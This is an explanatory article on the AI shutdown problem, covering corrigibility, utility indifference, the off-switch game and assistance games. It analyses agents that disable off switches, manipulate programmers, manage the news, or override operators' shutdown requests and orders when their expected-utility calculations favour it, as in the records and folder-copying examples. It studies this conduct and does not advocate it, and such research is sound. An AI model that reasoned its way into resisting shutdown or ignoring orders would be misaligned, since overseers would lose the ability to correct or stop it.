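# How an AI system uncertain about human preferences can decide whether to accept shutdown

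## The shutdown problem and the idea of uncertain goals

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a capable AI system that shuts down when people ask it to, does not interfere with the asking, and otherwise does its work well. Ordinary software does not pose this problem because someone can simply end the process. The problem arises with systems that can plan around an off switch, because a system that has stopped running can do nothing more to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. One line of work tries to address the cause of this problem by building systems that serve human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. A shutdown request then counts as evidence about what people want, and the system may do better by its own standard through deference, which means letting the human decide and abiding by the decision, even if it is to shut the system down.

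### Utility, probability and evidence

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, which in this subject usually means how good it is for the human. A letter that arrives today might score 10, one that arrives next week 4, and a lost letter 0. An action's expected utility is the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a courier delivers the letter today with probability 70% and otherwise loses it, using that courier has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. An expected utility maximiser is a system that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

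Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence (the posterior) from its probability before (the prior). In the rule's easiest form, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If a damp patch appears under 80% of leaking pipes and 10% of sound ones, its likelihood ratio in favour of a leak is 8. If one in five pipes leaks, the prior odds of a leak are 1 to 4. A damp patch raises them to 8 to 4, so the posterior probability of a leak is two thirds.

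In a 2008 conference talk, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the usual reason for describing a machine as an expected-utility maximiser. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. An economic theorem shows that an agent avoids such exploitable patterns only if it behaves as though it maximised some expected utility, and Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would drift towards that ideal. Whether real systems do so is an open question, but the ideal is still the natural place to test a shutdown proposal because any problem is easiest to see there.

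### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Omohundro (2008) introduced the argument with a chess-playing robot, and Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, repeated it in more detail. The robot's utility function rewards only winning games. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so a future in which it is unplugged scores very low. Any action that makes unplugging less likely scores higher, and an expected utility maximiser takes the highest-scoring action it can find. Harm to the person holding the plug does not count against the action, because the utility function has no term for it. The robot also has reason to resist changes to its goal. If someone tries to make it play checkers as well, it will play less chess, which is a loss under its present utility function.

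Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Scientific American*'s *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, even if no one built in a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites his short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If there is a 5% chance that someone presses the switch while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, disabling it raises the chance of coffee from 95% to 100%. A robot whose utility function counts only coffee would therefore disable the switch.

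The conclusion has limits. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said a system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them, which leaves room for other terms in the utility function. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes exceptions to the related claim that agents preserve their goals. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then deal with it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects more bluntly that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside its search space. This is correct for a chess program, which searches only over moves, none of which can unplug or protect a computer. The argument for these drives requires a system whose options include actions that affect its own off switch, as its proponents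 mostly grant.

### The problem as Soares and colleagues stated it

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) treated the worry as a design problem. Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, and the fourth at Oxford. They accepted that simple machines can be shut down without difficulty, but said the problem begins when an agent can consider disabling its shutdown code, manipulating its programmers, or building other agents that have no shutdown button.

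Their broader term is corrigibility, the property of tolerating or helping human attempts to correct, change or shut down a system. They ask at least four things of a corrigible system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Shutdown is the small test case. An agent takes an action, the programmers then press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. Soares and colleagues look for a utility function with these properties:

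1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It gives no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It leads the agent to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In every other respect the agent pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility function until somebody presses the button and a separate shutdown utility function afterwards. The agent's incentives then depend on how much utility the second function assigns to shutting down. Suppose that normal work is worth 10, that the programmers press the button with probability 30%, and that shutting down is worth 2. Leaving the programmers alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. A trick that lowers utility by 1 but guarantees that nobody presses the button yields 9, so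 the agent plays the trick. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, leaving the programmers alone yields 13 and getting the button pressed for certain yields 20, so the agent prefers to have it pressed. An agent that cannot reach the button itself might then do something harmful so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception do not fix the design, because the agent still has an incentive to resist and will look for forms of influence that the penalties, as worded, do not cover.

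A payment of exactly 10 balances the example, but only until circumstances change. An agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it had the day before. Soares and colleagues therefore tried a variant of *utility indifference*, a technique due to their co-author Stuart Armstrong, in which the payment adjusts itself. Write $U_N$ for the normal utility function, $U_S$ for the shutdown one and $a_1$ for the agent's first action. After a press the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction:

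$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

When the shutdown button is pressed, the correction adds the utility the agent expected if nobody pressed it and subtracts the utility it expected from the shutdown goal. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent will not give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

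That success causes two failures. First, an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site would not put even a trivial amount of effort into making the machines halt on a shutdown command, because the correction compensates it in full for whatever goes wrong after a press. Second, the agent can gain by pressing its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The correction treats the pressed cases as equally good, so the plan scores 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. They concluded that the problem was wide open, and added that even "shut down" lacks a clear meaning for an agent halfway through putting up a building.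 The agent might endanger people by dropping the controls at once, or keep parts of itself running for days to take the building apart.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, uses three outcomes to give a general reason why tuning the numbers keeps failing. The button is pressed in one outcome and unpressed in the other two, one of which is better than the other. A useful agent will spend resources to get from the worse unpressed outcome to the better one, but if it is also well-behaved, it will spend nothing to swap either of them for the pressed outcome, or the reverse. On a single scale of utility, the pressed outcome would then have to equal both unpressed outcomes, which is impossible because they differ in value. Later researchers have tried to patch indifference or to give up the single scale. The proposal about uncertain goals keeps the scale and changes what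 the agent knows about it.

### Serving preferences the system does not fully know

Russell's article sets out three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. Off-switch research took up the idea because it gives a machine reason to treat being switched off by a person differently from being shut down by accident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot knocked out by lightning has learned nothing about its work, whereas a robot switched off by a sensible person has probably learned that something was wrong with what it was doing. The difference doesn't matter to an agent with a fixed goal, since shutdown sets back that goal equally in both cases.

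The formal model is the assistance game, in which the human and the system both try to maximise the human's utility function, but only the human knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this game under the name in its title, often shortened to CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's utility function from their behaviour. For example, a robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee. In the cooperative version, the robot should then bring the person coffee rather than start wanting coffee for itself.

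An assistance game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and both actions. It also has a set of possible preference parameters, written θ, and a reward function. Once θ is fixed, this function assigns each state and pair of actions a reward, which is the utility gained at that step. At the start, the initial state and θ are drawn at random from a prior that both players know, and only the human sees θ. At every step both players act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward. They try to maximize the expected total reward, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Fern and colleagues had earlier studied assistants that cannot observe the human's goal, but they treated the human as part of the environment, whereas CIRL treats the human as a player who has a reason to teach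 the robot.

In an example from the CIRL paper, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a human working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, the robot takes this as a sign that the human values the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes people always act as if they were working alone would misread this choice.

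Theory is well ahead of practice here. Earlier implementations had around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scales the method to an environment with about 10^400. Exact solutions are generally infeasible because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient algorithms for games that repeat over many rounds. Their guarantee approaches a fraction 1 − 1/e, roughly 63%, of the best joint strategy's reward, and the paper proves that guaranteeing any larger fraction is computationally intractable.

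Uncertainty also does not ensure that a person can steer the robot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a block-building game in which the human wants one of two shapes. The human's most informative move is the only good move for one shape and one of two equally good moves for the other, so its likelihood ratio is at most 2. If the robot gives the true goal a prior of 25%, seeing the move raises that probability to at most 40%, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. When the prior is below one third, the human cannot prevent this by moving blocks. To fix this, they propose a robot that reads the move as a deliberate signal.

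### When uncertainty makes a difference

Building uncertainty into the goal is not enough. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace the possible rewards with their average and behave exactly as before. In the office supplies example, suppose the human now makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If every value of θ was equally likely at the start, a robot that sees two staples now considers all values between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples have an expected worth of 90 × 5/6 = 75, fifty of each 50, and ninety paperclips 15. A robot that knew θ was 1/6 would calculate the same values and make the same choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any assistance game in which the robot acts alone after a learning phase, extending a result from Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Such a robot has as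 much reason to protect its off switch as the coffee machine does.

An off switch in human hands breaks the condition, because the human decides before the robot acts, and the decision depends on what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the off-switch game, the simplest assistance game about shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +20 or −12, for an average of 4. If a coin flip replaced the human and blocked half of all proposals at random, proposing would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to act at once. A human who can tell the cases apart blocks only the bad one, so proposing is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. The action's average value is still 4, but proposing is worth more because the human's decision carries information about the action.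 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does worse by proposing.

Soares and colleagues had doubted the whole approach a year earlier. A system that maximises people's inner satisfaction, but is uncertain what produces it, would accept evidence about whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the programmers made it uncertain about the wrong thing. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) used worked cases to argue a related point, that the system has an incentive to obey only while its model treats the instruction as informative, and that a programming error can remove this incentive. Under the proposal, designers therefore no longer have to write down the right goal, but they do have to specify correctly which goals the system considers possible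 and how it connects human behaviour to them.

### An agent halfway through a job

For example, an agent might be halfway through moving a company's records when its operator asks it to shut down. Continuing is worth +10 to the company if it is harmless and −30 if it is harmful, and shutting down is worth 0. The operator asks for shutdown in 90% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones, so a request is good evidence of harm but not proof. These numbers are invented for illustration. They don't include the probability of harm before the request, which depends on what the agent has learned about this company and its records.

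Before anyone asks it to shut down, the agent must decide whether to leave its off switch working. It also needs an estimate of what the company wants, and its designers choose what evidence can inform that estimate, such as the operator's past orders and corrections or other signs of what people prefer. When a shutdown request arrives, the agent must decide what the operator meant and how much to revise its estimate. The designers must plan for wrong assumptions about people that no amount of data will correct, and for an agent that has handled thousands of similar jobs and become almost certain that the current one is harmless. They must also decide how much of the response to leave to the agent's inference and how much to fix in advance with a rule that applies whatever the agent has concluded.

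## What it is worth to leave the off switch in place

An agent that serves human preferences might still disable its off switch if it expected to serve them better without one. To find out when it would, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the expected value of each of the agent's options before anyone has reached for the switch. The agent doesn't yet know what the human will decide, so it has to value that decision the way a house buyer values a survey before ordering one, by averaging over what the surveyor might find and what the buyer would then do.

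### The off-switch game

Let $U$ be the value of the robot's action to the human. As in any assistance game, only the human knows $U$. The robot's belief about $U$ is a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first, and the human chooses only if the robot waits for the human's decision.

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
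| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | $U$ |

Acting at once includes anything that takes the decision away from the human, such as disabling the off switch. Shutdown's value of zero is only a reference point, so $U$ measures how much better or worse the action is than shutting down.

$U$ depends on facts as well as preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked a key fact the human knew. An agent moving a company's records may understand that the company wants its data intact but not know that another team is writing to the old database this afternoon. The agent can learn about either preferences or facts from the operator's decision on whether to shut it down.

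The model is simplified to one human and one decision, and it assumes that asking takes no time and that tampering with the switch carries no penalty. The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about $U$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that other sources could change the result.

To describe how the human behaves, let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets an action worth $U$ go ahead. Deferring then has an expected utility of $E[\pi(U)\,U]$, acting at once has $E[U]$, and switching off has 0. The incentive to defer is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

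$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\ 0\}$$

If Δ is positive, the robot does best to leave the switch working. Deferring differs from acting at once only when the human presses the switch. Each press gains $-U$, which is positive if the action is bad and negative if it is good, so the average gain over acting is $E[-U(1-\pi(U))]$. Deferring differs from switching off only when the human lets the action go ahead, so the average gain over switching off is $E[U\pi(U)]$. Δ is the smaller of these two gains.

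### A human who never errs

A rational human, in this model, lets the action go ahead if $U$ is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise. Every press then avoids a loss and every go-ahead collects a gain, or at worst nothing. Putting this behaviour into the two gains gives

$$\Delta = \min\{\Pr(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\ \ \Pr(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\}$$

Neither quantity can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring. If it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both quantities are positive and deferring is strictly best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove both results in their Theorem 1. For the earlier action, equally likely to be worth +20 or −12, the two quantities are 10 and 6, so Δ is 6.

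A robot that is 99% sure its action is good still gains from a rational human's veto, because the human uses it only in the other 1% of cases. The size of the gain depends on the robot's confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot this gain, Δ, against the mean and spread of the robot's belief when that belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve). Δ grows as the belief spreads out and shrinks towards zero as the belief narrows. It also falls as the mean moves away from zero in either direction, because a human will rarely overrule a robot that has good reason to expect a very good or very bad result.

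Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a simple numerical example, which *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells with an assistant called Rob and an owner called Alice. Rob is considering whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. The expected utility of booking is the midpoint of that range, 10, so booking is better than doing nothing.

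Suppose Rob asks first. There is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth more than zero to Alice, and in those cases it is worth 30 on average. In the other 40% of cases, she refuses and gets zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ is 8. The other calculation also gives 8, because there is a 40% chance that asking prevents a bad booking, which loses Alice 20 on average.

Neth then shifts the range to run from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better by half a point. But if the question interrupts Alice in a meeting and that leaves her one point worse off, Rob should book without asking. Theorem 1 guarantees that Δ is never negative, but Δ can still be too small to outweigh the burden of asking.

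### Deferring and learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older result on the value of information, whose standard form Neth attributes to Good (1967). An agent that chooses now gets the expected utility of whichever action looks best, while one that learns something first gets, on average, the expected utility of whichever action looks best afterwards. Good proved that learning first is never worse in expectation. If what the agent learns changes which action looks best, it expects to gain from switching, and otherwise it does what it would have done anyway.

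In the off-switch game, the robot learns from a rational human's decision whether $U$ is positive or negative, which is all it needs to choose between acting and stopping. Deferring to a rational human is therefore worth exactly as much as learning the sign of $U$ before choosing.

Neth points out that learning and deferring can differ, because an agent that learns keeps all its options, while an agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after hearing "no". That option is worthless if every "no" is correct, but it can be worth something if some might be mistakes. Neth shows that Rob may then do better by not asking.

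Good's theorem also requires that the agent maximise expected utility, that learning be free and leave the available options and the utility function unchanged, and that the agent be certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real systems will meet these conditions. For example, a designer might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such agents sometimes turn down free information because they also give extra weight to the risk that it misleads them. Some agents that use vague probabilities instead of exact ones also turn down free information. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and if an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some decision in which it does better to refuse information.

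Designers could respond by building expected utility maximisers, but Neth answers that many people care about risk and ambiguity themselves, so an assistant that could not share this attitude would serve them less well. The argument about faulty updating is harder to avoid because it applies to any physical machine, but it shows only that a case of refusal exists, not that such cases are common. Neth replies that a single refusal could be irreversible, which is fair if the aim is to prove that the machine always defers. How often a machine refuses still matters a great deal to someone choosing between designs.

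### When the human can be wrong

Theorem 1 assumes a human who never errs. Suppose instead that a robot is certain its action is worth 10, but there is a 5% chance the human will switch it off by mistake. Deferring lowers the robot's expected payoff by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, with no offsetting benefit, because the robot has nothing to learn from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot certain of its action's worth defers only to a perfectly rational human.

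Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, a car that offered its passenger an obvious way to switch it off would be acting recklessly. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to the school. Something may be wrong with its driving, but a toddler would struggle to identify the problem, let alone respond sensibly. They add that the argument is about limited reasoning capacity and clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

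Most people fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfectly rational human. To cover that range, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational human, who chooses the better option more often but not always:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The parameter β sets the amount of noise. With β = 10, the human approves an action worth +30 about 95% of the time, one worth +10 about 73% of the time and one worth −10 about 27% of the time. The human is more likely to make a mistake when less is at stake. As β approaches zero, the human becomes perfectly rational, and as β grows without limit, the chance of approving any action approaches 50%.

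Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of the human's policy, and $C$ is the event that the human corrects the robot by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, so the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the best guess is to stop, so the human corrects it by letting it act.

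The proof uses the identity $E[U f(U)] = \mu E[f(U)] + \sigma^2 E[f'(U)]$, which holds for any normally distributed $U$ and any smooth function $f$. Setting $f = \pi$ gives the value of deferring, $\mu E[\pi] + \sigma^2 E[\pi']$. If $\mu$ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth $\mu$, so deferring is worth $\sigma^2 E[\pi'] - \mu(1 - E[\pi])$ more. If $\mu$ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so deferring is worth $\sigma^2 E[\pi'] - |\mu|E[\pi]$ more. In both cases, $|\mu|$ is multiplied by the probability of a correction.

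The term |μ|Pr(C) is the expected loss from corrections if they were unrelated to $U$, like equally frequent power cuts. The other term is the expected gain from the human's tendency to correct the robot in the right cases. The slope $\pi'$ measures how much more likely the human is to approve an action as it gets better, and the average slope is a rough measure of the human's rationality. The average slope is multiplied by σ² because the human's response to the action's value can help only if the robot doesn't already know that value.

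For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals $E[\pi(1-\pi)]/\beta$. It is small if β is large or if the human nearly always gives the same answer, since the robot could then predict that answer without asking. If the mean is exactly zero, the robot has no best guess for the human to overrule, so the term that counts against deferring disappears and the robot defers to any noisily rational human, however large β is.

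The size of the effect is easier to see with numbers. Take the first hotel case, with its mean of 10 and standard deviation of about 29, but replace the flat range with a normal distribution so that Theorem 2 applies:

| Alice's noise level | Chance she approves a booking worth −20 | Credit for informed corrections | Cost of corrections | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rational) | 0% | 10.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
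| β = 20 | 27% | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| β = 60 | 42% | 3.3 | 4.6 | −1.3 |

With a rational Alice, Δ is close to the 8 from the flat range. At β = 20 she makes many mistakes, but Rob should still ask. By β = 60 her answers are only slightly better than guesses, so Rob should book without asking. The toddler in the car is an extreme version of the last row. The variance is small because the car has little uncertainty about what to do, the noise is high, and the mean is well above zero because the drive is worth completing.

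Few people would object to the car's conclusion, but its reasoning may bother them more. The toddler loses the switch because the car expects poor decisions, and an adult whom the car judged equally confused would lose it for the same reason. The game includes no right to stop the machine that is independent of how well the person decides. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the conditions for deference: the machine must have calibrated uncertainty about the objective, and it must model human interventions as sufficiently rational signals of that objective. Both conditions concern the machine's beliefs, so a competent adult can lose the off switch if the machine is mistaken in either.

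### Dropping the bell curve

Theorem 2 assumes that the robot's belief follows a normal distribution and that the human's mistakes follow a logistic curve. The agent moving records fits neither assumption. Continuing its job is worth either +10 or −30, which is not a normal distribution. A noisily rational operator would make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but this one fails to stop 10% of harmful jobs, where 30 points are at stake, and stops only 5% of harmless ones, where 10 are. Matching the first error rate would require a β of about 13.7, while matching the second would require about 3.4.

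Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to remove both restrictions. They also wanted to fix a problem in the theory, since game theory assumes rational players and a human who presses buttons at random isn't one. So they replace the human who sometimes errs with one who is always rational but sometimes has the opposite utility function, and therefore picks the worse option on purpose. Before the robot moves, a lottery settles what the action is worth and which utility function the human has. The robot knows the odds of the lottery but not the result. The two players want the same thing unless the human has the opposite utility function, in which case whatever one gains the other loses.

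The robot's best move then depends on five numbers:

1. the probability that the action is good
2. the average gain if it is good
3. the average loss if it is bad
4. the probability that the human decides correctly when the action is good
5. the probability that the human decides correctly when the action is bad

Deferring to the human is better than acting at once if the losses the human is expected to prevent are larger than the gains the human is expected to prevent by mistake. This condition is easier to use than Theorem 2, and for many purposes it summarizes the whole game better.

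*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls the assumption of a human who minimises utility counterintuitive, and instead models the human as a boundedly rational player whose choice sends a signal. The criticism is plainly right as psychology, but it changes none of the numbers in the original game. With only two options, the wrong one is also the worst one, whatever the reason for choosing it. The criticism would matter if the human had a third option, such as pausing the robot to ask a question. Most mistakes would then be mild, so it would be inaccurate to assume that the human always errs by choosing the worst option.

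The five numbers are enough only if the human's error rate doesn't depend on how much is at stake, although Wängberg and colleagues describe their result as covering arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of irrationality. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 2 or 38, and the human always approves the large one but approves the small one only half the time. When the action is good, deferring is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 38 = 19.5 on average. The five-number formula multiplies the average approval rate of 75% by the average gain of 20 and gets 15. The formula therefore undervalues deferring to people who err mostly on small matters.

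That problem goes away when there is only one possible gain and one possible loss. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game similarly, so that the robot is uncertain about only two yes-or-no questions: whether the human prefers the action to the off switch, and whether the human will act rationally.

### How likely harm has to be

The records example has the same simple form. Let $p$ be the probability, before the operator has said anything, that continuing the job is harmful. The agent can carry on regardless of what the operator says. It then gains 10 if the job is harmless and loses 30 if it isn't:

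$$10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p$$

If it defers, 95% of harmless jobs continue, and so do the 10% of harmful jobs that the operator fails to stop. Every other job ends at zero:

$$0.95 \times 10(1-p) - 0.10 \times 30p = 9.5 - 12.5p$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of deferring:

$$(9.5 - 12.5p) - (10 - 40p) = 27.5p - 0.5$$

The advantage is positive if $p$ is more than 0.5/27.5 = 1/55, or about 1.8%. Below that, the agent estimates that it would serve the company better by disabling the switch or ignoring the request. Counting only the jobs that the operator stops gives the same answer. Stopping 90% of harmful jobs saves an average of 27 points per harmful job, and stopping 5% of harmless ones loses an average of half a point per harmless job. At 1.8%, there are 54 harmless jobs for every harmful one, so the total loss equals the total saving.

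The agent could also shut itself down without waiting for the operator. This is better than carrying on once $p$ passes 25%, and better than deferring once $p$ passes 76%, where $9.5 - 12.5p$ reaches zero. The agent therefore defers to the operator when $p$ is between 1.8% and 76%, and shuts itself down above 76%. Δ is largest, at about 6.4, when $p$ is 25%, because the agent is then indifferent between continuing and shutting down and gains the most from the operator's decision.

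Now let the operator become more nervous and stop half of the harmless jobs, while still catching 90% of the harmful ones. Deferring is worth $0.5 \times 10(1-p) - 3p = 5 - 8p$, and its advantage over carrying on is

$$(5 - 8p) - (10 - 40p) = 32p - 5$$

The threshold above which the agent gains by deferring is now a 5/32, or 15.6%, probability of harm. An agent that puts the probability at 10% would gain 2.25 by deferring to the first operator but lose 1.8 by deferring to the nervous one. It therefore has a reason to work around the nervous operator's switch, even though the job is the same.

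Missed harms raise the threshold much less than needless stops do. If the operator stops only 5% of harmless jobs but catches only half of the harmful ones, the advantage of deferring is $15p - 0.5(1-p) = 15.5p - 0.5$, and the threshold is still only 3.2%. The odds of harm at the threshold are the gain from a harmless job times the share of harmless jobs stopped, divided by the loss from a harmful job times the share of harmful jobs stopped. Ten times as many needless stops raise the odds tenfold, whereas catching roughly half as many harmful jobs only about doubles them. At the earlier, higher catch rate, raising the loss from a harmful job from 30 to 60 halves the odds and lowers the threshold to 0.9%.

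This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument for safety. A sensible operator who suspects an agent may be dangerous will stop it at the slightest doubt, and many of those stops will prove unnecessary. As the agent learns to expect unnecessary stops, it has less reason to accept any shutdown. High stakes give it more reason to accept, but only if it recognises how high they are.

### The price of extra doubt

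Designers could try to keep $p$ above the threshold by making the agent more doubtful than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this idea with a designer who builds a robot for a customer the designer has never met. The designer knows roughly how much customers in general value the action, perhaps from market research. The robot gets a noisy reading of how much this customer values it. To make the robot more deferential, the designer can program it to treat the reading as less reliable than it is, which leaves the robot with a wider range of possible values for $U$.

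They find that making the robot more uncertain about what the customer wants strengthens its incentive to defer. But the robot's average value to customers is highest when it is as uncertain as a correct application of Bayes' rule would leave it. Beyond that point, the robot defers more but is less useful to the customer. The loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it needs some idea of what the customer wants to pick which action to propose. A robot with no idea would always defer, but it would propose the wrong actions.

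In the records example, suppose that 1% of jobs are harmful but the designers program the agent to believe that 20% are, so it always defers. Over 1,000 jobs, the operator stops about 50 harmless ones, which loses the company 495 points, and 9 of the 10 harmful ones, which saves it 270. The company ends up with 225 points less than the 9,600 it would have earned if the agent had ignored the operator. Many companies would accept a loss of about 2% to keep a working off switch, especially if they weren't sure that only 1% of jobs were harmful. The loss is far larger with the nervous operator, who stops 495 harmless jobs, so the company loses 4,950 points to save the same 270.

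Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Near the threshold, this requires a lot of precision. If 3% of jobs are harmful, deferring to the first operator gains the company about a third of a point per job. An agent that estimates the rate at 1% would expect deferring to lose nearly a quarter of a point per job, so it would override the operator on every job.

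## Inferring preferences from past orders and corrections

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about what its action is worth. A working agent has to form that belief from evidence, and past orders and corrections are an obvious source. How the agent learns from them affects how often it obeys later ones.

### From orders to a belief about preferences

Preference inference means estimating a person's utility function from what they do or say. The Bayesian method has five steps:

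1. List the candidate utility functions.
2. Give each candidate a prior probability.
3. State how a person with each utility function would behave.
4. Update the probabilities on what the person actually did, using Bayes' rule.
5. Take the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior.

Suppose an agent copies folders for a company, and an operator orders it either to copy quickly or to check every file. If the company cares mainly about speed, a quick copy is worth 2 more than a careful one. If it cares mainly about accuracy, a careful copy is worth 4 more. The agent gives each possibility a prior of 50% and assumes the operator is noisily rational, with β = 2. The operator would then order a quick copy 73% of the time if the company values speed and 12% of the time if it values accuracy. An order for a quick copy therefore favours speed by a likelihood ratio of about 6.1,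 and an order for a careful copy favours accuracy by about 3.3.

After two quick orders, the odds in favour of speed are about 38 to 1. If the operator then orders a careful copy, the odds fall to about 11.5 to 1, or a probability of 92%. A quick copy is still worth 0.92 × 2 − 0.08 × 4 ≈ 1.5 more on average than a careful one, so the agent copies quickly and disregards the order as a probable slip. A second careful order lowers the probability to 78%, and the agent still copies quickly. A third lowers it to 52%, below the two thirds at which the two methods are equally good, so the agent complies. If the operator's first order had been for a careful copy, the agent would have complied at once. After ten quick orders, the agent would switch to careful copying only after 15 careful orders in a row.

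When the evidence is behaviour in a task with many steps, this method is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines its goal as computing a posterior over reward functions from a prior and a model of how the person's choices depend on the reward. The usual model treats the person as noisily rational and scores each action by its long-run value. There are normally too many reward functions to list, so programs sample them in proportion to their posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir averaged such samples, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that they showed acting on the posterior mean minimises the expected loss.

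The method suits orders and corrections because it doesn't need a complete demonstration of the task. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says the method accepts disconnected pieces of behaviour and works even when the demonstrator makes mistakes. More recent versions keep the same steps. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner can also choose the situation in which it sees the next demonstration, to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible.

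### When the robot should overrule an order

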